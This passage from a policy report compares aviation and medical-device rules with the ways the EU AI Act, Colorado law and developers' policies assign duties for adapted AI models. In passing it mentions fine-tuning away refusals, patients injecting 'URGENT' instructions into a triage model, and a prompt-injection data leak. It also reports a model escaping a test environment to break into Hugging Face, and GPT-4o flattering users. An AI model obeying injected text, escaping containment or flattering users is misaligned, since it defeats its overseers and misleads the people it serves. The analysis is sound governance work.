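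It is somewhat circular to decline to require reports because too little data exists to justify requiring them. The FDA answered that more reports wouldn't help much, because hospitals often fail to notice that a repair caused a fault, service histories are poor, and reports don't give a failure rate without a count of the devices that worked. These are fair objections, but the agency could have asked servicers for those counts. It chose instead to leave data collection to a voluntary effort by the companies and hospitals involved.

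The decision was probably still right for ordinary repairs, because a servicer works to the maker's specifications and independent repair keeps hospitals' costs down. The 2018 evidence is a poor basis for leaving design changes unregulated, and the FDA didn't use it that way.

### Reprocessing single-use devices

American hospitals began cleaning and reusing some single-use devices in the late 1970s. The maker decides whether to label a device for single use, and the FDA doesn't require proof that reuse would be unsafe. As with Intuitive's counter, the label may reflect a real hazard, such as a narrow tube that nobody can clean properly, or it may reflect the maker's preference for selling a new device each time.

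In August 2000 the FDA decided that a company or hospital that reprocesses a single-use device has the same duties as its original manufacturer, including getting clearance for the types of device that need it. In 2002 Congress also required reprocessors of certain devices to submit data on cleaning, sterilisation and performance. They must also put their own name on the device, so that doctors know whom to tell about problems.

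Doctors thread some catheters into the heart to map its electrical signals. The reprocessor of such a catheter, for example, has to show that a used one can be cleaned and sterilized, and that it still works like a new one after the maximum number of cycles the company allows. In practice, it tracks each catheter, inspects and tests it every time, and throws it away at the limit. Most hospitals that use reprocessed devices leave this to specialist companies, since few want to become manufacturers to save money on catheters.

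The best official review of reprocessed devices' safety record is a January 2008 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FDA had examined 434 adverse event reports from 2003 to 2006 that mentioned reprocessed devices. It found 65 in which a reprocessed device was involved and might have contributed to the harm. The problems were similar in kind to those doctors reported with new devices. The GAO concluded that the available information didn't indicate an elevated risk, but that the data weren't good enough for a rigorous comparison.

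That evidence is old and incomplete, and hospitals may not always record that a device was reprocessed. It is still better than anything the FDA had on servicing ten years later, partly because reprocessors have to report and their names are on the products. But it can't be used to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of which devices reprocessors choose. They tend to avoid devices they can't clean reliably or that would fail the tests, and the legal burden gives them a good reason to.

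A company that takes on a manufacturer's duties for an altered device may still not get the original manufacturer's help. Biosense Webster, part of Johnson & Johnson, sells a system for mapping the heart and sends specialists to help doctors run it. It refused to send them when hospitals used catheters reprocessed by other companies. One of those companies, Innovative Health, sued, though its catheters had FDA clearance. In May 2025 a California jury found that Biosense Webster had broken antitrust law and awarded Innovative Health $147 million in damages, which the law triples.

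### Matching the cases to AI adaptations

| Device change | Who checked it before use on patients | Closest change to an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| New scan protocol at Cedars-Sinai | At most the hospital | A new system prompt or setting |
| Reset counter on a robot instrument | The reset company, and later the FDA for one type | Removing a limit that the developer built in |
| Reprocessed single-use device | The reprocessor, and the FDA where clearance is required | Retraining an open-weight model and selling it under the adapter's name |
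| Repair to the original specification | The repairer | Reinstalling the same version of a model |

A hospital that rewrote the message sorter's instructions or changed its confidence setting would be in much the same position as Cedars-Sinai. It would be using controls that came with the product, and it could do a lot of damage within hours. A rule that leaves settings to the user would not catch this unless the product itself could detect that something was wrong.

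The software company could build its own version of Dose Check. If the sorter labelled 4% of messages "now" when the company tested it, a hospital with 500 messages a day should see about 20. Chance alone would produce a count as low as five less than once in 10,000 days, so if the number fell that far, the product could warn the hospital and ask someone to confirm the settings. This check would be less reliable than Dose Check, because a scanner can calculate the dose before the patient is exposed, while a sorter may label exactly 20 messages "now" and still leave out the one from the woman with the heavy arm.

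Resetting a counter is more like fine-tuning away a model's refusals, or writing a scaffold that gets around a restriction. The adapter may say the restriction is needlessly strict, and sometimes it is. For example, a filter that blocks all talk of overdoses is a nuisance in a product for emergency doctors. The developer may reply that the restriction is essential, but the developer may also sell a competing medical product. The FDA's approach to the scissors is a reasonable way to settle such disputes. Someone other than the developer reviews the adapter's evidence, and the adapter takes responsibility for the changed product.

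This works only if the adapter can obtain the product it wants to test. Rebotix could buy EndoWrists, open them and run them until they broke. The adapter of an open-weight model can do the equivalent, but a company that rents a hosted model can test only what the developer lets it access.

Reprocessing is the most encouraging precedent for giving a third party all of the maker's duties. It fits a company like Cursor, which did most of Composer 2's training itself. It fits an ordinary fine-tuner less well, because a reprocessor tries to restore a device's known performance. A used catheter has to do what a new one does, so the reprocessor can compare them directly. An adapter wants its model to behave differently from the original, so matching the original can't be the only test. The software company could still compare the two models on refusals, but it would need a separate standard for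 sorting messages.

Swissair's entertainment network is a better guide to the danger of giving a model new tools than a scanner or a pair of scissors. Every original part may keep working exactly as specified, and the danger comes from connecting the model to the tools. None of the device cases closely matches that kind of change.

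## What the operator must do

An airline is responsible to the FAA for the condition of every aircraft it flies, even when another company maintains it. American hospitals have much more freedom with their devices. Organisations that deploy AI have few duties specific to AI so far, because the EU has delayed its main rules for them and Colorado's law takes effect only in January 2027. Many of the rules they must already follow come from the model's developer.

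### Airlines and aircraft owners

Under eCFR's *§ 91.403 General*, the owner or operator of an aircraft is primarily responsible for keeping it airworthy. The owner or operator can't fly the aircraft past the maker's mandatory replacement times and inspection intervals unless the FAA has approved different ones.

An airline can pay someone else to do its maintenance but remains responsible for it. eCFR's *Subpart L* requires the airline to supervise the important work, make contractors follow its manual, and send the FAA an updated list of those contractors every month. Mechanics can't inspect their own work where the manual calls for an inspection. The airline must also keep checking whether its maintenance programme is effective and correct any weaknesses, including in the parts a contractor runs.

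On long flights over oceans, a twin-engined airliner may have to fly for hours on one engine if the other fails, so the monitoring rules require the airline to track how often engines shut down in flight. On most routes that go more than three hours from an airport, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours over 12 months. An airline with 20 twin-engined aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, logs 160,000 engine hours and can have three shutdowns in that time. After a fourth, it must look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days.

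The FAA also approves each airline's crew training. Captains generally have a proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training in between.

### Hospitals and doctors

Device law has nothing comparable for the people who use devices. A 1997 federal provision bars the FDA from interfering when a doctor uses a legally marketed device to treat a patient for any condition, including one the label doesn't mention. This off-label use is common in children because makers seldom run trials on them. The maker, however, generally may not promote such uses. State medical boards and malpractice courts deal with doctors who use a device badly.

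Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep their equipment safe, but since 2013 federal guidance has let them depart from the manufacturer's maintenance schedule for many devices if they assess the risk first. They must still follow the manufacturer's schedule for imaging equipment and medical lasers. Each hospital decides which surgeons may operate with a da Vinci robot and how much practice those surgeons need.

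Suppose the FDA had cleared the message sorter to rank messages "for review by a nurse", and the hospital then stopped the nurse's review. The 1997 provision protects a doctor's judgement about a particular patient. It is unclear whether the provision would also protect a hospital that ran the software on every message without that review. Either way, the FDA has little direct power over hospitals.

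### Article 26 of the AI Act

The EU's rules for deployers fall somewhere between these two regimes. The European Commission's *Article 26* applies only to high-risk systems, and its main duties would affect the hospital as follows:

- Instructions: the hospital must use the sorter as the provider's instructions direct. If they require a nurse to read every "this week" message by the evening, dropping that check breaks the law. If they don't mention it, the hospital may be in the clear.
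- Oversight: it must assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system. The Act sets no staffing level and requires no repeat checks, and the hospital stays free to organise its own staff.
- Input data: as far as the hospital controls the input, it must be relevant and representative. Patients write the messages, but the hospital decides whether to connect a clinic whose patients mostly write in Polish.
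- Monitoring: if the hospital has reason to think that the sorter may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
- Logs: it must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. With a hosted sorter, the software company may hold most of them.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies this duty to public bodies and private companies that provide public services. They must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to the authorities. The duty covers stand-alone high-risk uses such as emergency triage, so a public hospital would have to do the assessment if its sorter counts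 as triage, but not if the sorter is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Unlike an airline, the hospital needs no licence to run the system, no outside body approves its training, and no failure rate triggers a review. Article 26 could still have helped the woman with the heavy arm, because a provider that took it seriously would have written the evening check into the instructions. The article won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act's separate transparency rules, such as telling people when they are talking to an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

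### Colorado's law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have given both developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops that duty and focuses on explaining decisions to the people they affect.

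It covers software that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. From 1 January 2027 a deployer of such software must:

- tell people that it uses the software
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the software's part in it, within 30 days
- tell people who ask how to correct wrong personal data, and let a human reconsider the decision as far as is commercially reasonable
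- keep records for three years.

The definition of human review is stricter than anything in Article 26. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. But the review happens only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it.

The Act's "developer" is usually the company that adapted the underlying model. The company that trained the model counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted the model for such decisions, and it doesn't count if another company built the model into a product without its actual knowledge. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring the software, but the Act doesn't require deployers to follow them.

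It also exempts most of what hospitals do. Its main provisions don't apply to Colorado hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law, except in employment decisions, or to the companies that process data for them. Medical devices under FDA oversight are exempt too. The hospital would owe its patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Full coverage wouldn't have helped much in this case, since a letter sent within 30 days can help someone who was refused a flat but would come too late for a patient having a heart attack.

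Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The state published draft rules in October and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 more months. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. A lawsuit by xAI could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

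California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but cover less software. As IAPP explains, they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. A company can therefore avoid them by having a person review the output, if that person understands it and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a person in making the decision.

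### Uses that neither law covers

| Use of a frontier model | Article 26 | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing tenants for a private landlord | Generally no | Yes |
| Sorting patients' messages at a hospital | Probably | Mostly no |
| Writing software and changing a company's servers | Generally no | No |
| Talking to children through a toy | Only if toy law requires an independent assessment | No |
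| Answering someone's questions about their own chest pain at home | No | No |

Both laws base a deployer's duties mainly on the decision a model influences, rather than on what the model can do. A company that gives a coding agent the passwords to its servers could cause far more damage than a landlord who relies on a faulty tenant score, yet the company would usually have no duties as a deployer under either law. The same is true of a laboratory that uses a frontier model to plan experiments on viruses. Other laws may apply, such as those on computer crime or laboratory safety, and Colorado passed a separate chatbot law in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 26 does not cover private users.

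### Developers' private rules

Developers cover part of this gap with usage policies, which customers must accept to get access. OpenAI's policies, effective October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as medicine, employment, credit and insurance. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires businesses to have a qualified professional review health advice before it reaches a consumer, and to disclose that they used AI.

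The hospital probably broke a rule like OpenAI's when it stopped the evening check, because nobody read the "this week" messages until their turn came. OpenAI would have had trouble noticing. The hospital might not have known about the rule, since it bought the sorter from the software company, which has to pass on the developer's terms.

Developers also train models to rank the instructions they receive. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (December 2025 version) puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, then system instructions, then instructions from the business that builds on the model, then the user's. Below these come defaults that a business or user can change. OpenAI calls the business a "developer", but here it would be the adapter. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, works similarly. Anthropic sets the outer limits, a business (an "operator") customises the model within them,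 and users can adjust whatever the business leaves open. For example, a business could restrict Claude to questions about appointments but let patients choose the language.

Businesses can't override some of Anthropic's protections for users. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should still refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk, tell them what it can't help with, and admit to being an AI if they sincerely ask. These protections would matter a lot if the software company let the model write replies, but they don't help patients while the sorter only outputs a label that patients never see.

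The software company should also build the sorter to pass each patient's message to the model as quoted text, which has no authority by default under OpenAI's ranking. Patients will soon learn to write "URGENT, please put this first", and the model may obey if the software passes the message as a user's instruction.

The model is trained to follow the ranking of instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. Further training can weaken this behavior, as it can weaken refusals. Whoever adapts an open-weight model can write instructions at every level, including those a host would normally reserve for itself.

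### The FoloToy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. The Singapore company FoloToy sold one of them, a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Kumma told the testers where to find knives, matches and pills, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual fetishes.

OpenAI's policies already prohibited uses that endanger or sexualise children. Within days of the report, OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing, and did not need a regulator's approval to do so. Futurism reported that FoloToy's website now offered OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models for the toy.

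OpenAI could act that quickly because the bear depended on its servers. But it acted on a consumer group's findings, even though its own model had been producing the answers all along. A suspension also doesn't stop a toymaker from switching to another company's model. The families who operated the bear had no training and no legal duties as deployers, so its safety depended entirely on the companies upstream.

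Suspension can also disable products that had nothing to do with the reason for it. If a developer cut off the software company over some other product, the hospital's sorter would stop working the same day.

### Can deployers carry these duties?

BSA argues that deployers are generally best placed to arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. They have the best view of how a product is used, but several studies suggest that many lack the information or practice to do these tasks well.

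*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks with some independence. The companies behind 25 of them disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The index mostly measures public disclosure, so a large customer may learn more privately. Still, a deployer choosing between two products often can't compare their safety from published information.

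Almost all the agents also depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, apart from some Chinese products. A hospital that buys a second sorter as a backup may therefore get the same underlying model, with the same trouble recognising heart attacks.

Many hospitals don't test the models they buy. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. The models were mostly older and simpler than a fine-tuned language model, which is harder to test.

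Human oversight can also fail when the human is an expert. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. All of them would presumably meet Article 26's competence and training standard. A nurse who sees the label "this week" before reading a message could easily make the same mistake, so anyone checking the sorter should read the messages without the labels.

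### What the hospital can check and demand

The hospital can do such a blind check without anyone's permission. If one in 500 of the messages labelled "this week" is really an emergency, a nurse who reads 1,500 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. At half a minute each, that takes about 12.5 hours. The hospital can also compare the labels with its own emergency admissions over the following two days, though this comparison will miss patients who went elsewhere or died at home. Before launch, the hospital can run the sorter alongside the nurses for a few weeks without acting on its labels.

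It can't inspect the training data, find out whether other hospitals have seen the same mistake, or tell whether a fault lies in the original model or in the software company's changes. If the model runs on someone else's servers, it may not even notice when the version changes. For these it depends on its suppliers, and it could ask for the following in the contract:

- A trial on the hospital's own past messages before it pays, with separate error rates for emergencies and for each main language.
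- Warning before any change of model, with enough time to repeat the trial.
- Complete logs, including the model version, for several years instead of six months.
- A switch that turns off the sorter everywhere it runs, and a tested plan for sorting messages by hand.
- A list that names one company as accountable for each task, with someone who answers the phone at night.

The last item is based on the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. The framework works through a case in which an attacker slips instructions into a chatbot's input and gets it to reveal personal data. The model's developer is accountable for the model's vulnerability to this attack and for documenting it, and the cloud company is accountable for containing the damage. The company that built the chatbot should have limited what the chatbot could access, and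 the deployer should have decided which data it was allowed to use. Without a list of these responsibilities, each company can blame another.

A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get all this. Most American hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, which could demand the same terms for hundreds of hospitals at once.

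## Updates, incident reports and recalls

A hospital that finds a mistake in its message sorter usually can't correct it, because the software company controls the product and the developer controls the model underneath. Someone has to report the fault to whoever can repair it, and the repair has to reach every other hospital with the same fault. Aviation has binding rules for both steps. Medical device law relies heavily on hospitals to report faults, and they often don't. AI law mostly requires reports to go to regulators, and the model's developer may never hear of them.

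### Defect reports and airworthiness directives

US airlines have about four days to report a long list of failures to the FAA, including fires, engine shutdowns in flight and serious cracks in the structure. They must also report any other defect they think may endanger an aircraft, so the rule can cover new kinds of fault.

Aviation manufacturers have their own duty to report defects. ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2023), from a trade association of repair companies, reproduces section 21.3 of the FAA's certification rules. Under that section, the holder of a type certificate must report any defect in its product within 24 hours of determining that the defect has caused one of a set of dangerous events. Holders of supplemental type certificates (STCs) have the same deadline for defects in their modifications.

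Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the maker doesn't have to report a failure that it blames on improper maintenance or use, or one that someone else has already reported to the FAA. The first exception lets a maker avoid reporting a design weakness by treating it as misuse. But the airline sends its own report to the FAA whatever the maker decides, which limits the harm.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design are likely to share, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The design's owner must then develop the necessary change and make it available. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* lists this among an STC holder's duties. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with the directive, which applies even if the aircraft's owner has altered the part in question. If the alteration makes the prescribed repair impossible, the aircraft's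 owner must propose another and get the FAA's approval.

Directives can get software fixed within days. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 dropped suddenly without a command from its pilots, and several passengers needed hospital treatment. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On 28 November the European regulator ordered airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next passenger flights, in most cases by reinstalling the previous version. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the fix. Airlines could act this quickly because the old software still existed and they knew which version each aircraft was running.

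### Device reports and recalls

American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices within ten working days. The manufacturer then normally has 30 days to report to the FDA. It must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they recurred. The deadline is five working days when the manufacturer must act urgently to prevent substantial harm.

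Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If the sorter labels a message about crushing chest pain "this week" and a nurse notices and phones the patient in time, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone, even though the software company would learn a lot from the near miss.

A medical device "recall" can be a return to the factory, a repair on site or a software update. The manufacturer has ten working days to tell the FDA about a recall made to reduce a health risk. The FDA can order a recall if a device would probably cause death or serious harm, but it has rarely done so. Even then, the order binds the manufacturer, which has to tell hospitals to stop using the device, whereas an airworthiness directive binds the aircraft's operator directly.

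The evidence is old, but it consistently shows that hospitals under-report problems with medical devices. In 1986 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990, so that figure is a poor guide to today's rate. But starting in December 2015, after the duodenoscope infections, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that some hadn't reported deaths or serious injuries, or had no adequate procedure for reporting them. The FDA thought these hospitals were probably not unusual.

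Reports about AI devices often contain too little information to be useful. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 FDA reports on devices with machine learning. They judged that 108 possibly involved the AI and that 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. A report on the message sorter would have the same problem if it recorded only that a patient with a heart attack waited too long.

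### How an AI incident reaches a regulator

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report to the national authority, or ten if someone died. The provider must then investigate and correct the system.

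The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would give the hospital 24 hours to contact the software company. If the company didn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital would have to take over the company's reporting duties. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the sorter, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

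The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use. The software company might therefore blame the hospital, which stopped having someone skim the less urgent messages every evening. That defence looks weak, because the draft covers foreseeable misuse and hospitals buy this kind of software partly to save staff time.

If the sorter is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as ranking one ethnic group's messages lower. The software company would instead report the missed heart attack under EU device law, which has similar deadlines. That law requires member states to encourage hospitals to report but lets each country decide whether to make reporting mandatory.

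The July 2026 amendment delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not change Article 73's start date of August 2026. The article therefore has practically no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027.

National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident reported to them under Article 73. For systems built by the model developer's own corporate group, reports under the amended Act generally go straight to the AI Office, though not for medical devices. In either case, the Commission could notice that several products built on one model share a fault, but Article 73 doesn't require it to tell the developer.

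### What developers must report

Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. They must also analyse the root cause and include any related near misses they have detected.

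Read literally, this covers the woman with the heavy arm, because the Code includes harm to which a model indirectly led and sets no minimum number of victims. But the developer can only report incidents it knows about, and the Code doesn't oblige adapters and users to tell it. It only asks signatories to make reporting easier by informing them of any direct channels. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage reporting a little.

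The first real test of Article 55 involved no adapter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

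*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. OpenAI could report the July incident because it happened on its own systems. A developer would find it much harder to see a pattern of missed heart attacks across 60 hospitals.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both laws cover incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or theft of model weights that leads to injury, but not a wrong label on one patient's message.

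The table follows the missed heart attack through each set of rules.

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Does it count? | Where the report stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the sorter is high-risk but not a medical device | Hospital to software company and authority; company to authority | Yes, from December 2027 | The Commission |
| EU device law | Software company to device authority | Yes | The device authority |
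| US device law | Hospital to software company; company to FDA | Yes | The FDA, and possibly the developer |
| Article 55 and the Code | Developer to AI Office | Probably | It never starts unless someone tells the developer |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developer to state | No | It never starts |

### Does anyone have to tell the developer?

US device law comes closest to requiring deployers to tell developers about incidents. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. If a company investigates a complaint and finds that an outside party contributed to the problem, the standard requires the two to exchange relevant information. A software company would therefore have to contact the model's developer, but only after establishing that the model was partly at fault. That would require running the message behind the complaint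 through the original model, which may no longer be available.

The AI Act's reporting articles contain no such step. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the software company and its model supplier, but that agreement covers the help the supplier gives the company. The parties could add a duty to report faults to the developer. Williams and colleagues include incident reporting among the obligations that lawmakers could place on companies that modify models.

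Adapters and hospitals also have a reason not to report incidents. The hospital may have broken the developer's usage policy when it stopped the evening check, and it could lose access to the model if it reports this frankly. Aviation partly addresses this problem with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since the 1970s for pilots, mechanics and others. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A developer could, for example, promise not to suspend customers for mistakes they report promptly.

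A simple improvement would be to make the software company send the developer a copy of any incident report, without the patient's details and without first having to prove that the model was to blame. The developer would receive many reports about faults that weren't its own, but only it could compare reports from all its customers.

### When the model changes underneath a product

Corrections can also cause faults. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between the two versions. The share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person would delete the marks, but a program that passes the model's output straight to another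 program would fail. The models are old, and the study measured changes in behaviour more than in ability, but an adapter's software depends on the model's behaviour.

A model update that improves overall accuracy can still make results worse for some patients. Suppose the old version correctly labels 950 of 1,000 test emergencies and the new one 960. The new version may have fixed 40 of the old mistakes and made 30 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple showed in 2024 that training an extra adapter could reduce negative flips by up to 40% when a product moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

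Many developers let customers "pin" a dated version so that upgrades don't reach them automatically. Pinning helps a great deal, but a hosted service depends on more than the model's weights. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, and a hospital that had pinned its version would have had no warning. In the worst hour, one of the faults sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers.

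Updates can also destroy evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation, and the draft guidance counts software updates and changes to log files among such alterations. The article places this duty on the software company but not on the developer, so the developer could retire the version that mislabelled the message while the company was still investigating.

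Model retirement is hardest on companies with regulated products. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. A company that needed a new clearance would therefore have almost no time to choose a model, rebuild the sorter and test it before applying.

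### Changes approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get future changes approved along with the original product. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the results meet the agreed criteria. Any other significant change needs a new submission.

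For the sorter, a plan might allow the software company to move to a newer version of the same developer's model. The protocol could require the new version to:

- catch at least 95% of emergencies in a fixed set of test messages
- do no worse than the old version in any of the main languages
- run alongside the old version for two weeks, while nurses read every message that the two label differently.

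The test set would need to be large. With 400 emergencies, a measured rate of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the company couldn't tell whether the new version was slightly worse.

This works only if the company can keep using the old version until the new one passes the test. When a developer hosts the model, the company loses access to the old version on the date the developer retires it. If the replacement fails the test, the company has to find another model or stop selling the sorter. The plan also can't cover a change that the developer makes without telling anyone.

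The FDA also seems unlikely to approve such a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. Under its guidance, a plan should cover specific changes that the maker can verify, and a switch to the developer's next model, whatever it is, is not very specific. A plan limited to minor updates of a named model, with strict tests, would have a better chance. Contracts would have to cover the rest, including notice, overlap between versions and a guaranteed minimum life for each one.

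The FDA regulates products according to their intended use, so a general-purpose model is not a medical device unless its developer offers it for a medical purpose. A product that a company builds on the model for diagnosis or treatment can be a device. In a paper for an advisory committee meeting in November 2024, the FDA recognised that the makers of such products may know little about another company's model and may not control changes to it. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. At that time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Neither meeting gave device makers a right to information or notice from a model's developer.

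### Withdrawing a model

The developer of a hosted model can correct it for every customer almost at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the update, faster than any airline or hospital could replace its equipment. But the faulty update had reached users just as quickly, and OpenAI's own testing had not prevented its release.

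Deleting the official copy of a model's weights slows new downloads and breaks software that fetches the model automatically, but it doesn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Other people's copies stayed available, and users could still run the ones they had already downloaded.

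Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer of an open-weight model could stop distributing it, warn known users and publish a corrected version. The power covers the model's provider, so the Commission might need other laws to make hosting sites and cloud companies remove their copies.

Authorities have more control over products built on the model. Under the AI Act's market surveillance rules, they can make the software company correct the sorter or take it off the market, even if the developer has disappeared. If a regulator issued the same order for every product built on a faulty model, the effect would be close to that of an airworthiness directive. Like the FAA, the regulator could let a company that had altered the model propose its own repair and prove that it worked.

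The regulator would first have to find those products. The FAA's aircraft register lists each aircraft's make and model. The EU is setting up a database of stand-alone high-risk systems, but providers don't have to enter the name of the underlying model. Adding that field would take very little effort, and authorities would then know which companies to contact when a model proved unsafe. It wouldn't help with someone who runs a private copy to do harm, because that person would ignore a recall.

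## Arguments for placing duties upstream, downstream or on both

Nearly everyone in this debate would give each company in the chain some duties. They disagree about who should carry the heaviest ones, partly because they have different harms in mind. People who worry that a model will help a novice make a pathogen usually want to regulate the developer, while those who worry that medical software built on a model will miss heart attacks look first at the software company and the hospital.

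### The case for regulating developers

A few companies train frontier models, but thousands adapt them. Williams and colleagues report that the Hugging Face website hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could keep a permanent team at each frontier developer, but it could not visit 18,000 organisations.

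Large developers also have the money and staff to comply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, point out that companies in a concentrated industry are easier to monitor and have more of a reputation to lose. But they also cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who has argued that such industries become powerful lobbyists and capture their regulators.

Products also inherit a model's faults. If the model is poor at recognising heart attacks that patients describe in everyday words, every message sorter built on it starts with the same weakness. A single fix by the developer would do more good than separate workarounds at 60 hospitals. In a passage that Curl and Rozenshtein quote, Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell argue that the essential role of regulation is to prevent harm from unsafe AI designs, which only the designer can do.

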